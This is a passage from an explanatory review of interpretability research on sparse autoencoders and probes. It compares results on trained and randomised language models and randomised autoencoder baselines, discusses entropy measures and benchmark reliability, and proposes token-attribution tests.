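The published examples fit this explanation. Each of the nine features shown from the random models activates most strongly on a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". One feature is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, which have little in common except the token. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argued that such features explain the similar scores, because descriptions like "active on this word" are the easiest to write and test.

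The noise control supports this too, because its scores fell almost to chance once words no longer had fixed vectors. However, the noise also gave the trained layers inputs unlike any in training, which would disrupt whatever they had learned. Running a random model with fresh noise at every position would help separate these effects.

The number of features may partly explain why larger models showed a smaller gap. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The autoencoders for the smallest model had 32,768 features, too few for one per token, while those for the largest had five features for every token. The small autoencoder on Pythia-1b had only 4,096 features and similar scores, which counts against this explanation, but 4,096 features may be enough to cover many of the most common words.

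Text may also contain sparse structure beyond single words. Suppose an input vector is x = Fz, where the columns of F are feature directions and only a few entries of z are nonzero. A random weight matrix W turns x into

Wx = (WF)z.

A random layer changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder could find them after the layer as well as before it. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a random two-layer network with ReLUs. Its outputs were fairly easy to describe with few features even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, so random layers may create sparsity as well as preserve it. They did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

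Trained embeddings add structure because related words have similar vectors, so one feature could respond to several related words even though every block is random. However, the version with random embeddings also had high scores, so trained embeddings are not necessary for them.

Similar problems affect probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT model with completely random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The probe used activations averaged over all tokens, which probably still contained information about the words in each review. The paper recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the result of the same analysis on a randomized one.

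### Which measures separated the models

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share pₜ of the activation in a feature's strongest examples falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

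The noise control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions, so high entropy alone does not make a feature meaningful. Entropy and interpretability are more informative together. In the random models, features that were active on many different tokens were generally harder to describe. Only the trained models had features of this kind that still matched their descriptions well. Averaging the interpretability scores over all features hides them among the single-word features.

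Earlier comparisons had also found differences. The forum discussion quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features were active on single tokens, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare in the data.

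### Randomizing the explanation tool instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder. High scores in this test may reflect what the model learned, since the rest of the autoencoder can still adapt to the model, whereas high scores on a random model may reflect structure in the text.

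There were three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The frozen encoder has random weights that largely determine when each feature is active, and training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

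The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. Sparse probing selects the one or five features that best predict a concept, such as sentiment or profession, and measures their accuracy. Causal editing swaps feature values between words. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

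| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| No useful features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

No single baseline in the table comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every test, so the table supports a weaker claim than Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them. Their headline comparison uses the probing result from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen one. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature,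 and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The last row of the table, which is not from the study, matters most for causal editing. An edit that does nothing fails to change the chosen fact but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B confirms this, scoring 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance. Measured from a floor of 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table improved only about a quarter as much as the fully trained autoencoder. On the other two layers, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps there mainly show that editing barely worked.

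The soft-frozen decoder came closest in reconstruction and editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any learned direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder has essentially no chance of containing an arbitrary true feature's exact direction, but a partial match of 0.6 could still be very useful.

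Interpretability and probing scores depend on when features are active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines let the encoder learn, so their good results are not surprising. With BatchTopK, the type of autoencoder in the table, the soft-frozen decoder had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Randomizing the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that the interpretability score tests, therefore changed the score.

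Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This is stronger evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

No direct published reply turned up. The closest is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the benchmarks that Chanin describes as complementary to this work. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and compared their benchmark scores with their true quality. For features within the autoencoders' capacity, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and recovery of the true directions was 0.70 with one selected feature, so probing does provide some information about quality. But with 16 selected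 features, almost every autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test this easy could give a good autoencoder and a partly random one similar scores.

Chanin also measured how much scores change when only the evaluation's random seed changes. For another autoencoder on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, scores from two single runs of one-feature probing had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder's gap of 0.029 is below this threshold. With five features, the threshold was 0.012 and the gap was 0.052, so probing with five features is the better way to compare these two autoencoders.

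### From features to token scores

These studies don't show whether token attributions depend on a model's weights. A feature description summarizes when an internal feature is active across many texts, while a token attribution measures how much a word contributed to one output. A random model can have a feature for the word "small" even if the attribution scores for the words in a prompt change completely after randomization.

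A weight randomization test compares two explanations of the same input, whereas Heap and colleagues compared average quality scores, which can be equal even when the trained and random models have entirely different features. Their experiment would be more like a weight randomization test if it matched each feature from the trained model with the most similar feature from the random model and measured how often both are active on the same tokens.

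Token scores could be tested directly, without an autoencoder. The tester could save a trained Pythia model's answers to several hundred prompts, then compute token scores for those answers with the trained weights, the initial weights and matched noise. Comparing the scores prompt by prompt, with two random models as the baseline, would show how much of the token ranking depends on training. Adding partly trained versions of the model, one of the alternatives that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes, would show when the ranking develops during training.
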